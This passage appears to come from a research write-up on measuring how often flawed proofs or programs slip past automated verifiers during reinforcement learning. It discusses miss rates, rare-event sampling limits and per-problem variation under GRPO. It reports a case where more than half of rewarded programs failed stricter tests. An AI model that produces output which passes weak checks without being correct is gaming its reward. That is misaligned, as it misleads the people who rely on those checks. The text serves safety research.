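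This measures exposure directly, without separate estimates of propensity and miss rate. But whether a flaw becomes more or less common during training depends on its miss rate, so the experts would also need to label a random sample of rejected proofs. When a flaw appears in too few proofs to estimate its miss rate, planted errors can help, as long as the experimenter places them where the policy tends to make such errors.

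A dangerous flaw can easily be absent from a small sample. If a flaw appears in none of 4,000 proofs, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, which puts its exposure at no more than about 0.19 rewards a step. If it appears in none of 100, its exposure could still be as high as 7.5. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that a sample of $n$ outputs gives almost no information about how rare a behaviour is once its probability falls well below $1/n$.

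An average across problems can hide a flaw that is common on only a few of them. A flaw with a propensity of 0.1% might appear in 5% of proofs of one problem in fifty and nowhere else. GRPO compares proofs of the same problem, so training could reinforce the flaw there despite its low average. Zhang found three tasks where the initial samples contained no wrongly accepted programs, yet more than half of the programs rewarded in training failed the stricter tests. The untrained models had passed the weak tests on these tasks only one to four times in 16 attempts, which was too few to show that wrongly accepted programs were rare. The hardest problems therefore need the most samples, because they produce the fewest accepted proofs to examine.
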